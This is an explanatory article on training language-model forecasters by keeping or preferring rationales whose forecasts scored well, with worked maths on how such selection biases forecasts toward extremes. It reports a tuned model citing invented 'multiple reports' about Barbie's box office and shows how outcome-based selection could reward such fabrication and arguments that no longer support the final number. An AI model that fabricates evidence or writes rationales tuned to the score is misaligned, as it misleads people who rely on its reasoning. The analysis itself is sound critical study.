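# Selecting training rationales by whether the attached forecast resolved correctly

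## Resolved questions, probability forecasts and written rationales

Judgmental forecasting means using research and reasoning to estimate the probability of a future event, in fields such as geopolitics or business where the data are too thin for a statistical model. People have long done this in tournaments and on prediction markets, where traders bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Large language models now do it too. They usually write out their reasoning (the rationale) before giving a probability (the forecast). Once the outcome is known, anyone can score the forecast.

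Some developers use those scores to choose training material, a method called outcome selection. They have a model write many rationales, look up how each question resolved, and train the model to write more like the rationales whose forecasts scored well. They hope that sound reasoning produces good forecasts more often than bad reasoning does, so that selecting good forecasts also selects sound reasoning. But a forecast based on bad reasoning can also score well by luck.

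### One question from opening to resolution

In early 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament for AI systems. One question was whether OpenAI would file an S-1 before 15 March. An S-1 is the document an American company files to start going public. A question like this opens with a paragraph of background and resolution criteria, which define in advance what will count as a yes.

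Metaculus has published the prompt that its bots receive. It contains the question, the resolution criteria with their fine print, the date and a long summary of recent news. Before answering, the model has to write down how much time remains, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that leads to a no and one that leads to a yes. The prompt includes a reminder to lean towards the status quo, since the world mostly changes slowly. The last line of the response must be a probability.

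Suppose that in January the model writes that ten weeks remain, that no filing has appeared and that preparations of this kind tend to run late, and then forecasts 10%. The question resolves yes on the day a filing appears, or no if 15 March passes without one. The resolution, o, is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and it is the only external feedback on several hundred words of argument.

Training takes thousands of such questions, and waiting for live ones to resolve is slow. The *OpenForecaster* team, which openly released a model with 8 billion parameters, estimates that getting a useful signal that way would take at least weeks. Developers instead use questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff, the date of the newest text it learned from, and show it only news from before the resolution. The OpenForecaster team supplied passages from articles published up to a month before resolution.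 Mantic, a British forecasting startup, used about 10,000 questions from August 2024 to December 2025 and ran the research for each one in advance, as its staff describe in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. The model should not know the answers unless later information leaks in through the training data or the search results.

### Scoring the number

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, (f − o)². The 10% forecast above scores 0.01 if OpenAI does not file and 0.81 if it does. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Developers who use the score as a training reward flip or rescale it so that more is better.)

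Write q for the true probability, meaning the best probability anyone could give from the information available on the forecast date. Nobody ever observes q. But whatever it is, the outcome is 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q, so the expected score is

E[(f − o)²] = q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

Multiplying out both sides confirms the second step. The term (f − q)² is the forecaster's own error. It is zero only when f = q, so a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. The term q(1 − q) is due to luck, and no forecaster can remove it because it does not contain f. Luck adds 0.09 to the expected score when q is 0.1 and 0.25 when q is 0.5. When q is 0.5, even the best forecaster does no better than someone who says 50% to everything.

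A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the true probability. Many natural-looking scores are not proper. For example, suppose the score is the absolute difference between f and o, without the square, and q is again 0.1. Stating 10% then gives an average penalty of 0.18, while stating 0% gives only 0.10, so the rule rewards exaggeration. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, is proper like the Brier score, and Metaculus uses a rescaled version of it.

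Calibration is a different property, which requires that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this holds only in aggregate, so a single 70% forecast that resolves no does not show that the forecaster is miscalibrated. Calibration also differs from skill. In one Metaculus tournament of early 2025, 18.8% of the "will this happen by that date" questions resolved yes. Mantic's staff calculated that a forecaster who answered 18.8% every time in the next tournament would have earned 22.3 points, on a scale where a constant 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. That forecaster could be close to calibrated while knowing nothing about any particular question.

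### Three ways into training

Say the model writes four rationales on the S-1 question, ending in 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and that no filing comes.

The simplest way to use these rationales is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. Developers keep the rationales that pass some test and train the model to reproduce them by raising the probability it gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word). If the test is a Brier score below 0.02, developers keep the rationales ending in 5% and 10%, which count equally, and discard the other two. Danny Halawi and colleagues built a well-known pipeline of this kind in 2024. Their test compared each forecast with the crowd forecast, which combines the forecasts of people on a platform.

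Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of rationales for the same question, where the one with the better-scoring forecast is the "chosen" text. Let d be the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the model now gives a text and the probability given by a frozen copy of the model made before training. DPO minimizes −log σ(β[d(chosen) − d(rejected)]), where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the copy. This quantity shrinks as the model comes to favour the chosen text over the rejected one. The standard formula doesn't include the difference in score, so it treats the 5% rationale as the chosen text in the same way whether it is paired with the 10% rationale or the 40% one.

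In reinforcement learning, the model writes new rationales at every step, and each receives a reward, for instance 1 minus the Brier score. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), gives each rationale a weight equal to its reward minus the average reward of all the rationales on the same question. A positive weight makes every token of that rationale more likely in future, a negative weight makes every token less likely, and weights further from zero have a stronger effect. Mantic trained this way, with the Brier score as reward and eight rationales per group. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had earlier used related methods to train a 14-billion-parameter model to match the accuracy of much larger ones, on outcomes they call very noisy and delayed. The weights for the four rationales above are as follows.

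| Forecast | Brier score if no | Weight if no | Brier score if yes | Weight if yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | +0.051 | 0.9025 | −0.224 |
| 10% | 0.01 | +0.043 | 0.81 | −0.132 |
| 20% | 0.04 | +0.013 | 0.64 | +0.038 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.107 | 0.36 | +0.318 |

### The score is for the number, the training is for the text

In all three methods, the score depends only on f and o, but training changes the probability of the whole text. If the rationale that ended in 5% contains an invented precedent, training applies the same score to it as to the accurate sentences around it.

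The table also shows that a single question gives little information about which forecast is best. If q is 0.1, the 10% rationale earns the largest average weight over many such questions, about 0.026 against 0.023 for the 5% rationale, as it should under a proper score. But it never earns the largest weight on any one question, because the 5% rationale does if the answer is no and the 40% rationale does if it is yes. Even on average, the weights reward the forecast and not the argument itself. The central question about outcome selection is whether the arguments improve along with the forecasts. That depends on how closely sound reasoning and good forecasts go together in what the model writes, and on whether the model has easier ways to raise its score.

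Developers know of the problem. The OpenForecaster team moved most of their training away from yes/no questions partly because wrong reasoning can reach a correct guess and get reinforced. Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding a single realized outcome can produce rationales that explain the outcome rather than weigh the evidence. Developers still use outcomes because resolved questions are plentiful and they have little else. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) trains on the eventual outcome alone because detailed and correct reasoning about future events is hard to find.

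This matters because many customers want more than the number. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter on forecasting, argues that a bare probability is more useful to researchers who study accuracy than to people making decisions, who also need to know why something is likely and what would change it. Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, publishes *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales*, where readers can search the reasoning of three commercial systems alongside their probabilities. Hedge funds are the quickest to buy such forecasts, according to one founder in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, and Mantic has also worked for the British government.

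Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives an example of what such a customer gets. A system from the company FutureSearch estimated a 7% chance that the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and came with 212 sources. It gave four reasons: the number of cold viruses, a tight development schedule, people's reluctance to take daily precautions against a mild illness, and the difficulty of measuring a fall at all. A second AI system gave 8.8% and a skilled human 5–10%, so the number looks reasonable. But the question will not resolve for years, and a philanthropist deciding what to fund would be acting on the four reasons. If one of them were a habit of phrase that training had happened to reward, the philanthropist could fund the wrong work even if the 7% were exactly right.

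### AI forecasting in late 2026

Few people now dispute the accuracy of the best AI forecasting systems. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. Two months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the small group of people with the best forecasting records. ForecastBench is the institute's continuously updated test, but its superforecaster results date from 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that a comparison with a fixed baseline is not a live competition. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a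 stake in the matter, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new human round for the autumn.

Direct contests avoid this difficulty, and their results are also close. On 1 December, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters had beaten a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points.

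Most of these results are not successes for outcome selection. Mantic's staff wrote in March 2026 that the most successful tournament approach so far had combined an off-the-shelf general model with good tools for gathering context, and that, to their knowledge, these models had not been explicitly trained in forecasting. Mantic's own system beat most of the professionals in the Metaculus Cup of autumn 2025 without fine-tuning. The top system on ForecastBench in July, from the company Cassi, searches for current information, gathers forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning. Jeffrey Liang, who built the bot that won the September cup, spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

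Two results are exceptions. Lightning Rod, a company that employs several of the researchers behind the 2025 reinforcement-learning paper, uses real outcomes as training labels, as it explains in *How we built the number 1 AI forecaster*. According to its *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026), its small model Foresight-v3 ranked fourth on ForecastBench in early July, scoring 67.7 compared with 69.3 for the median superforecaster. In Mantic's later experiment, reinforcement learning on resolved questions raised an open model's score from 38.6 to 45.8 on the scale described above, slightly higher than the best general models in the comparison. So training on outcomes can clearly make a model's forecasts more accurate. But both scores depend only on the final probabilities, so a model with the same probabilities and worse arguments would have scored the same.

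## Keeping the rationales whose forecasts beat the crowd

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi, Zhang and two colleagues at Berkeley built the pipeline that tested forecasts against the crowd's, and it set the pattern for outcome selection. They wanted a model that would reason its way to a probability without step-by-step instructions. Little good human reasoning about forecasts existed for a model to imitate, and they warned that training directly on outcomes can spoil a model's calibration. So they had language models write the rationales and selected among them.

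The idea comes partly from *STaR* (2022), in which a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the process. *STaR* notes that where guessing often succeeds, as with yes/no decisions, many poor rationales reach the right answer, and it calls filtering them out an open problem. Forecasting shares this problem and adds one that arithmetic doesn't have, because a good rationale can also lead to a forecast that turns out wrong.

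### From 73,632 rationales to 6,000

The team collected 5,516 yes/no questions from five forecasting platforms and prediction markets. They used 3,762 for training, 840 for choosing prompts and settings (the validation set) and 914 for the final test. All the test questions opened after 1 June 2023, and all the others had resolved by then.

For each training question, the system searched the news twice with different settings, which produced two sets of article summaries. Two models, GPT-4-1106-Preview and Claude 2.1, answered from each set under four prompts, which makes 16 rationales per question. The best prompt instructed the model to restate the question, list reasons for no and for yes, rate the strength of each, give an initial probability, check it for over- or underconfidence, and then give a final probability. The team generated so many variants partly to raise the chance that at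 least one would beat the crowd, but this also raises the chance that one does so by luck.

They then selected and edited the rationales in three steps:

1. Keep a rationale only if its forecast had a lower Brier score than the crowd forecast.
2. Discard it if the forecast was more than 0.15 away from the crowd's.
3. Replace the number at the end with the average of the model's forecast and the crowd's.

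Of the 73,632 rationales, 13,253 (18%) passed. The budget covered training on only the most recent 6,000. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4-0613, an older version of GPT-4, because OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning on the newer one. They left the prompt's instructions out of the training text so that the model would learn which way of reasoning suits which question. The tuned model did pick up forms of reasoning from the prompts. For example, one prompt had asked for a decision tree, and the model later produced one without being asked, for a question about an Israeli attack on Iran.

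### What it takes to beat the crowd

Write c for the crowd forecast. A rationale passes the first step when (f − o)² is smaller than (c − o)². Subtracting one from the other and factoring gives

(f − c)(f + c − 2o) < 0.

If the question resolves no, then o = 0 and the second factor is positive, so the condition is f < c. If it resolves yes, the second factor is negative and the condition is f > c. A forecast therefore beats the crowd exactly when it is on the same side of the crowd's forecast as the outcome. Its distance from the crowd's forecast doesn't matter. If the crowd is at 0.3 and the question resolves no, forecasts of 0.29 and 0.01 both pass.

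If the true probability of an event is q, a forecast above the crowd's passes with probability q and a forecast below it passes with probability 1 − q. Suppose the crowd says 30% and the true probability is 40%. A rationale that forecasts 40% passes 40% of the time, while one that forecasts 20%, which is further from the truth than the crowd, passes 60% of the time. The worse forecast passes more often because the filter turns the Brier score into a pass or fail on each question. Averaged over many such questions, the score would rank the forecasts correctly, at 0.24 for 40%, 0.25 for the crowd and 0.28 for 20% (lower is better).

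The filter does reward some insight. For example, suppose the crowd always forecasts 30% on two equally large groups of questions. The true probability is 40% in one group and 20% in the other, and the news articles contain clues about which group a question belongs to. Three forecasting habits would fare as follows.

| Habit | Pass rate when q = 0.4 | Pass rate when q = 0.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
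| Reads the clues correctly (says 0.4, then 0.2) | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Reads them backwards (says 0.2, then 0.4) | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Ignores them and always says 0.2 | 60% | 80% | 70% |

A forecaster who reads the clues correctly does better than one who reads them backwards, as the developers hoped. But one who ignores the clues and always forecasts low does better than both. Halawi and colleagues report that 67% of the questions in the actual training set resolved no, so a forecaster who always went slightly below the crowd would have beaten it on those questions. The model can't follow this rule exactly because its input doesn't include the crowd forecast, but it can still learn to lower its forecasts whenever an event looks unlikely.

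Economists know a similar problem from contests between people. Witkowski (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, explains that even a proper scoring rule stops encouraging honesty if only the best score wins a prize, because forecasters can often improve their chances by reporting more extreme beliefs than they hold. The beat-the-crowd filter is a contest of this sort with two entrants, the model and the crowd, and the prize is a place in the training data. (Some acceptance rules do keep the incentive honest, but this one does not.)

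An example output in the paper shows how invented evidence could pass the filter. The question was whether *Barbie* would take at least twice as much as *Oppenheimer* on their opening weekend. The articles in the prompt contained projections, but the tuned model wrote that *Barbie* had already passed the mark, citing "multiple reports", and forecast 95% when the crowd said 73%. The question resolved no. This was a test question, so the rationale never went through the filter, which would have rejected it for a reason unrelated to the invented reports. If the model had forecast 85% on the same invented evidence and *Barbie* had done slightly better, the rationale would have passed, and the training text would have presented the invention as an example of good reasoning, with 79% at the end. If the crowd was right about the odds, *Barbie* had a 73% chance of reaching the mark.

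### The pull towards 0 and 1

Now suppose that the crowd is exactly right, with c = q = 0.3, and that the model's rationales are split evenly between forecasts of 0.15 and 0.45. Before filtering, they average 0.3. The low ones pass 70% of the time and the high ones 30%, so the survivors average

0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.24.

A model that learns to imitate the rationales that pass the filter will forecast 24% on average for events that happen 30% of the time. In general, if the crowd's forecast is c, the event's probability is q, and the individual forecasts lie at an equal distance d on either side of c, the average forecast that passes is c + d(2q − 1). This is below c when q is under a half and above c when q is over a half, so the filter makes forecasts more extreme. The shift grows with d, so scattered guesses produce more overconfidence than careful ones.

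Halawi and colleagues wrote that keeping only the outputs that beat the crowd could make the model overconfident. Their first correction caps d at 0.15. Without the cap, forecasts of 0 and 0.6 would also count, and the average of the kept forecasts would fall to 0.18. Their second correction averages the model's forecast with the crowd's, which halves the remaining shift and, in the example, raises 0.24 to 0.27. Both corrections reduce the bias, but neither removes it or changes its direction.

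The cap also has a drawback, because it discards cases where the model used information that the crowd had missed. The tuned model gave a 20% chance that Reddit would change or delay its new fees for developers before July 2023, while the crowd gave 40%. The model's rationale cited the chief executive's firm public statements and an internal memo saying that the protests would pass. The question resolved no. The reasoning was decent and the forecast beat the crowd's, but the cap would have deleted the rationale if it had been in the training data.

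Averaging causes a different problem because it changes the number at the end of the rationale but leaves the argument above it unchanged. In the worked example, a rationale supporting 15% ends in 22.5%, and one supporting 45% ends in 37.5%. The mismatch is never larger than 7.5 percentage points, and the new number is usually the better forecast, since the crowd was more accurate than the models. But sound reasoning has to support the probability it ends in, and this edit trains the model to finish with a number that its argument didn't produce. A reader of the rationale couldn't tell where the adjustment came from.

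The finished system was slightly underconfident. On the validation questions, events it rated very unlikely happened even less often than it predicted, and events it rated very likely happened more often. Halawi and colleagues suspect the cause is the underlying models' safety training, which may have taught them to hedge. In the discussion of the LessWrong post that announced the paper, *Approaching Human Level Forecasting with Language Models*, they add that the models avoid probabilities such as 5% or less even when the evidence supports them.

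The filter may have made this hedging worse. Suppose the crowd's forecast is 2% and all 16 rationales give forecasts between 5% and 15%. Since all of them are above the crowd, they all pass if the event happens and all fail if it doesn't. The only rationales kept from such questions are therefore those for unlikely events that happened, and training on them raises the model's forecasts for unlikely events. It is unclear how much this mattered, but the low pass rate is consistent with it. Only 18% of forecasts passed, whereas about half would have if they had been close to the crowd and evenly spread on both sides of it. The rule can thus push forecasts towards the extremes or towards 50%, depending on where the model's guesses lie relative to the crowd.

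### One outcome for all sixteen

The 13,253 survivors sound like a lot of evidence about which rationales are good, but all the rationales on one question share a single outcome. When a question resolves no, everything below the crowd and within the cap passes together, the careful arguments along with the careless ones. Sixteen rationales on one question are closer to one test than to sixteen. The number of independent tests therefore can't exceed the number of training questions, 3,762. (The total of 73,632 happens to be exactly 16 × 4,602, and 4,602 is the number of training and validation questions combined, so the true limit may be the slightly larger figure.)

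The 6,000 rationales used for training would come from even fewer outcomes, around 2,000, since each question contributed about three surviving rationales on average. Some of those questions are also related, because the platforms split some multiple-choice questions into several yes/no ones. Two thousand outcomes are enough to teach a model something general, such as how often things happen by a deadline. They are too few to show much about whether a particular style of argument is reliable, since distinguishing even two similar forecasters takes a great many questions.

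### What a gain of 0.007 can show

The full system averaged six forecasts, three from the newer GPT-4 without tuning and three from the tuned model. Halawi and colleagues then removed parts of it to see what each contributed. The last column shows how often the forecast was on the correct side of 50%.

| Set-up | Brier score | Correct side of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.149 | 77.0% |
| Full system | 0.179 | 71.5% |
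| Tuned GPT-4 alone | 0.182 | 70.7% |
| Tuned GPT-3.5 alone | 0.183 | 71.5% |
| Untuned GPT-4 alone | 0.186 | 70.6% |
| Untuned GPT-4 without news | 0.206 | 66.6% |

This was impressive at the time because no automated system had come so close to the crowd. Tuning improved the score by 0.007, about a fifth of the gap between the untuned system and the crowd, and about a third of the improvement from the news articles. The authors call the improvement significant, and told LessWrong readers that fine-tuning "helps a lot".

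The improvement is probably real, though the margin is narrow. Each score has a standard error of 0.002 to 0.003, which is likely too small, according to the paper, because the calculation treats repeated forecasts over time as independent. But every set-up answered the same questions, so surprising outcomes would have hurt them all, and the differences between them are steadier than the separate scores.

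It is harder to say what produced the improvement. Of the total, 0.003 appeared only when the tuned and untuned models' forecasts were averaged, and averaging different forecasters usually helps regardless of what they have learned. The remaining 0.004 could have come from at least three sources. The first is selection by outcome. The second is the quality of the rationales, since a newer GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 wrote them to train an older GPT-4, and a model can improve by imitating better models even without a filter. The third is the crowd forecast itself. After the cap and the averaging, every forecast in the training data was within 0.075 of the crowd's, so a model that learned these targets perfectly would mostly have learned to predict the crowd forecast, with a small shift toward the outcome.

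The result for GPT-3.5 makes the alternatives look quite plausible. Without news or tuning, this much weaker model scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%. With both, it came within 0.001 of tuned GPT-4. It seems unlikely that tuning made it nearly as good a reasoner as GPT-4. It seems more likely that both models learned what range of numbers to give for each kind of question, although GPT-3.5 did have the advantage of training on all 13,253 surviving examples.

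The last column of the table supports the same conclusion. Tuned GPT-4 was on the correct side of 50% 70.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for untuned GPT-4. This suggests that the Brier score improved almost entirely because tuning adjusted how confident the forecasts were, rather than which outcome they favoured. The evidence is not conclusive, because better reasoning can also move a forecast from 40% to 20%, which this column would not show.

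However, the effect of training on any single model may have been larger than 0.004, because the comparison sets a tuned older model against an untuned newer one, and the older version forecasts worse without tuning. A cleaner experiment would have trained the same model twice, once on the 6,000 selected rationales and once on 6,000 drawn at random, with the numbers averaged the same way. The difference between the two would show how much selecting by outcome contributed. The paper's three ablations do not include this comparison.

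Mantic's later experiment, described by Thinking Machines, comes closer. It compares one model before and after training and uses no crowd forecast, so the crowd's numbers can't explain the gain. Training added 7 points when the model had prepared research and forecasting tools, but 3 points when it didn't. Even after training, the model without them never caught up with the untrained model that had them, so good information still mattered more than training, as it did in 2024.

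The 2024 paper prints five rationales, and a LessWrong reader raised a good objection to one of them. On November 30, 2023, the tuned model gave a 20% chance that the American politician Kevin McCarthy would resign from Congress by the end of that day, when the crowd's forecast had dropped to 1%. The authors had treated this as hedging, but the reader thought the model had failed to notice that time had run out, which is a mistake in reasoning rather than confidence. The forecast's Brier score of 0.04 can't be used to tell which explanation is right. The authors replied that they had picked the examples by hand and cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from them.

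### Running the filter again

Halawi and colleagues suggest that, with more questions, developers could repeat the procedure, with the tuned model writing new rationales and the filter selecting among them, until the questions ran out. *STaR* also works in rounds, and its answers are reliable enough for gains to accumulate from one round to the next. With noisy outcomes and a pass/fail filter, the bias accumulates too.

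In the earlier example, c = q = 0.3 and the rationales are at 0.15 and 0.45. The low rationales pass 7/3 times as often as the high ones in each round. If every round uses new questions of the same kind and the model reproduces exactly the mix it trained on, the ratio of low to high goes from 1:1 to 7:3, then 49:9, then 343:27.

| Round | Rationales arguing for less than the crowd forecast | Average forecast without crowd averaging | Average forecast with crowd averaging |
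|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.17 | 0.28 |

Without averaging, the forecasts slide towards 0.15. Averaging pulls them back towards the crowd's 0.3 by halving the gap every round. But it doesn't change the text, so the scores can improve while the rationales remain one-sided. After three rounds, 93% of the rationales descend from arguments that the event was less likely than the crowd thought. Arguments for the other side have nearly disappeared from the model's writing, though they should count for something in a 30% forecast.

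Repeating the selection can also erase what the model has learned. Take the earlier example with two groups of questions, without the averaging, and suppose the model starts by choosing 0.2 or 0.4 at random. After one round, its forecasts average 0.28 in the group where the true probability is 0.4 and 0.24 in the group where it is 0.2, so they have begun to differ in the right direction. After ten rounds, they average about 0.20 in both groups. The lower forecast is more likely to win in each group, so repeated selection eventually eliminates the higher one.

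*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that a model repeatedly retrained on selected samples of its own output moves towards whatever earns the highest reward, while the variation in reward collapses. That is welcome if the reward measures the right thing, but here the reward is for beating the crowd, and the surest way to earn it is to stay on the likelier side every time. Mixing in data from outside the loop slows the narrowing, though *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) describes this as only a partial remedy and proposes alternating between conflicting rewards instead. For forecasting, the natural outside data would be rationales written by people, but the pipeline was built because those are scarce.

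## Ranking pairs of rationales by closeness to the outcome

In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, published a year after the Berkeley team's pipeline, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) removed the crowd from the procedure. They trained models only on the models' own rationales, ranked by how close the attached forecasts came to the outcome. Any gain therefore couldn't have come from copying a stronger model or learning to predict the crowd's forecast, as it could have in the earlier experiment.

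### Two forecasts on each question

The researchers collected 12,100 yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The 9,800 training questions resolved between July and mid-December 2024, and the 2,300 test questions resolved between 25 December and 23 January. They used two small models with 14 billion parameters each: Microsoft's Phi-4, and DeepSeek-R1 14B, a Qwen model trained to reason on the output of DeepSeek's much larger R1.

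For each training question, a model received the background, the resolution criteria and summaries of news from two weeks before the resolution, and wrote a rationale ending in a forecast. The researchers then ran the prompt again, up to four times, until the forecast differed from the first one. If it never did, they dropped the question. This left 9,427 questions with two rationales each.

For every pair, they measured the distance between each forecast and the outcome, |f − o|, and labeled the rationale with the closer forecast "chosen". They then trained each model on its pairs with DPO, setting β to 0.1 and adjusting only a small set of added weights. They also trained a control version of each model on pairs with randomized labels, so that the "chosen" text was unrelated to the outcome. The Brier scores on the test questions were as follows.

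| Model | Tuned | Random-label control | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.200 | 0.214 | 0.221 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.197 | 0.212 | 0.212 |

Training improved the scores by 7–10% and brought both models level with OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o, which scored 0.196. The gains over the base and control models were statistically significant. Every model answered the same 2,300 questions, but the significance tests treated the scores as if they came from separate sets, so a paired test would probably have given stronger evidence of the gains. The researchers report that accuracy levelled off after four or five passes through the data, but they describe no separate validation set. If they used the test questions to find the plateau, the results slightly overstate the tuned models' accuracy.

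### Why the likelier side wins

As with the beat-the-crowd filter, the higher forecast's chance of winning doesn't depend on what the two forecasts are. It wins if the question resolves yes, which happens with probability q. So whenever q is above one half, the higher forecast wins more often than it loses, even if it is far above q.

Suppose the event's probability q is 0.7 and the two rationales end in forecasts of 70% and 99%. The 99% rationale is chosen 70% of the time. Yet its expected Brier score is 0.29, which is worse than the 70% rationale's 0.21 and also worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

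The Brier score gets this right because of the size of its penalties. If the answer is yes, the 99% forecast scores better by 0.09, and if the answer is no, it scores worse by 0.49. Weighted by their probabilities, these come to an expected gain of 0.06 and an expected loss of 0.15. The ranking records only which forecast was closer, so it treats the two differences as equal. Squaring two distances never changes which one is smaller, so the ranking used by Turtel and colleagues would have been the same with the Brier score, the logarithmic score or any other score that improves as the forecast approaches the outcome. They note that squared error "naturally mitigates overconfidence", which is true of scores averaged over many questions but not of this ranking.

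The difference between the two expected Brier scores is

(l − q)² − (h − q)² = (h − l)(2q − h − l),

so the higher forecast is better on average when q is above the midpoint of the pair. The ranking favours it when q is above one half. The two disagree whenever q lies between one half and the midpoint. For the pair of 70% and 99%, the midpoint is 84.5%, so the ranking favours the worse forecast for every q from 50% to 84.5%.

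Ranking rationales by closeness to the outcome can penalize a model for using relevant evidence. Suppose new polls raise a candidate's true chance of winning from 10% to 30%. One rationale takes the polls into account and ends in a forecast of 30%, while the other leaves them out and ends in 10%. The candidate still has a 70% chance of losing, so the rationale without the polls has a 70% chance of ranking higher. Before the polls, a 10% forecast would have had a 90% chance of ranking above a 30% one, so the new evidence weakens the preference for the lower forecast but doesn't reverse it.

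The ranking, too, is a contest with one winner. Witkowski proves that such a contest cannot make honesty strictly the best policy if a fixed rule picks the winner, but that a lottery can if each entrant's chance of winning depends in the right way on the scores. For pairs, this would mean choosing the higher forecast with probability ½ + ½[(l − o)² − (h − o)²]. Averaged over outcomes, that probability exceeds one half only when h is closer to q than l is. In the example, the 99% rationale would win 46% of the time instead of 70%. However, many of the labels would be little better than coin tosses, which would make the training signal much weaker. Turtel and colleagues instead used the negative Brier score itself as the reward in their follow-up paper three months later, and kept DPO only as a baseline.

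### How far DPO pushes the odds

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. This model gives each text a hidden score and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often one text beats the other. With unlimited data, as Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, show, the loss is lowest when the model's score differences equal the logarithm of the odds of winning. Here the higher forecast wins with probability q, so the minimum lies where

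β[d(h) − d(l)] = log(q/(1 − q)).

As before, d measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely training has made a text. Training therefore multiplies the odds of writing the higher-ranked rationale instead of the lower-ranked one by (q/(1 − q)) to the power 1/β, which is 10 when β = 0.1.

| q | Odds of the higher forecast multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 7 |
| 0.60 | 58 |
| 0.70 | 4,800 |
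| 0.90 | 3.5 billion |

When q is 0.7, the multiplier is (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800. A model that used to write the two rationales equally often would now write the lower-ranked one about once in 4,800 tries. The formula doesn't use the two forecasts, so the multiplier is the same whether they are 70% and 71% or 70% and 99%.

The calculation assumes that the model is trained on many outcomes for similar questions with the same q, that it can assign any probabilities it needs to, that training reaches the exact minimum, and that there are only two forecasts to choose from. With three forecasts, the Bradley–Terry model no longer fits if each higher forecast beats each lower one with the same probability q. Every pair would need the same score gap, but the gap between top and bottom is the sum of the other two. Wills and colleagues point out that preferences can fail to fit in this way even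 when their order is consistent. The best fit still favours the extremes. With q = 0.7 and all pairings equally common, it multiplies the odds of the highest forecast over the middle one by about 320, and over the lowest by about 100,000.

In real training, each pair has only one outcome. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that a sufficiently flexible model can then keep lowering the loss by pushing the odds towards infinity, and that β affects only how quickly this happens. A model that pushed the odds that far would have memorized which rationale won each pair. Turtel and colleagues stopped after a few passes and adjusted relatively few weights, so their models had to rely mostly on patterns that many questions shared. The figure of 4,800 therefore indicates how strongly training pushes the models and in which direction,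 not where they ended up.

Fisch and colleagues also warn that the loss depends only on the ratio of the two texts' probabilities. Both texts can become less likely while a third text, absent from the data, becomes more likely. So a model trained on pairs of forecasts such as 60% and 75% could start to answer 90%.

### More near hits and a few more bad misses

The test scores spread out as the derivation suggests, but far less than the idealized optimum would imply. The table shows the share of test questions with very good and very bad scores.

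| Model | Brier score below 0.05 | Brier score above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, base | 23.2% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, control | 23.1% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, tuned | 32.8% | 8.5% |
| Phi-4, base | 21.0% | 7.3% |
| Phi-4, control | 20.4% | 6.4% |
| Phi-4, tuned | 35.7% | 8.9% |

A score below 0.05 means the forecast was within about 22 percentage points of the outcome, and a score above 0.5 means it was more than 70 points away. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, training added about 220 forecasts with scores below 0.05 and 24 with scores above 0.5.

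*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats forecasts close to 0% or 100% as a likely sign that a model isn't searching and reasoning properly. That suspicion is justified, but a model that starts out too cautious can improve by becoming more extreme. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found that language models tend to hedge towards 50%, so an event with a true probability of 85% might get a forecast of 60%. If two rationales for such an event end in 55% and 65%, their midpoint is well below the true probability, q, so the ranking and the Brier score both favour the higher forecast. The flaw in the ranking does no harm while the forecasts lie between 50% and the true probability.

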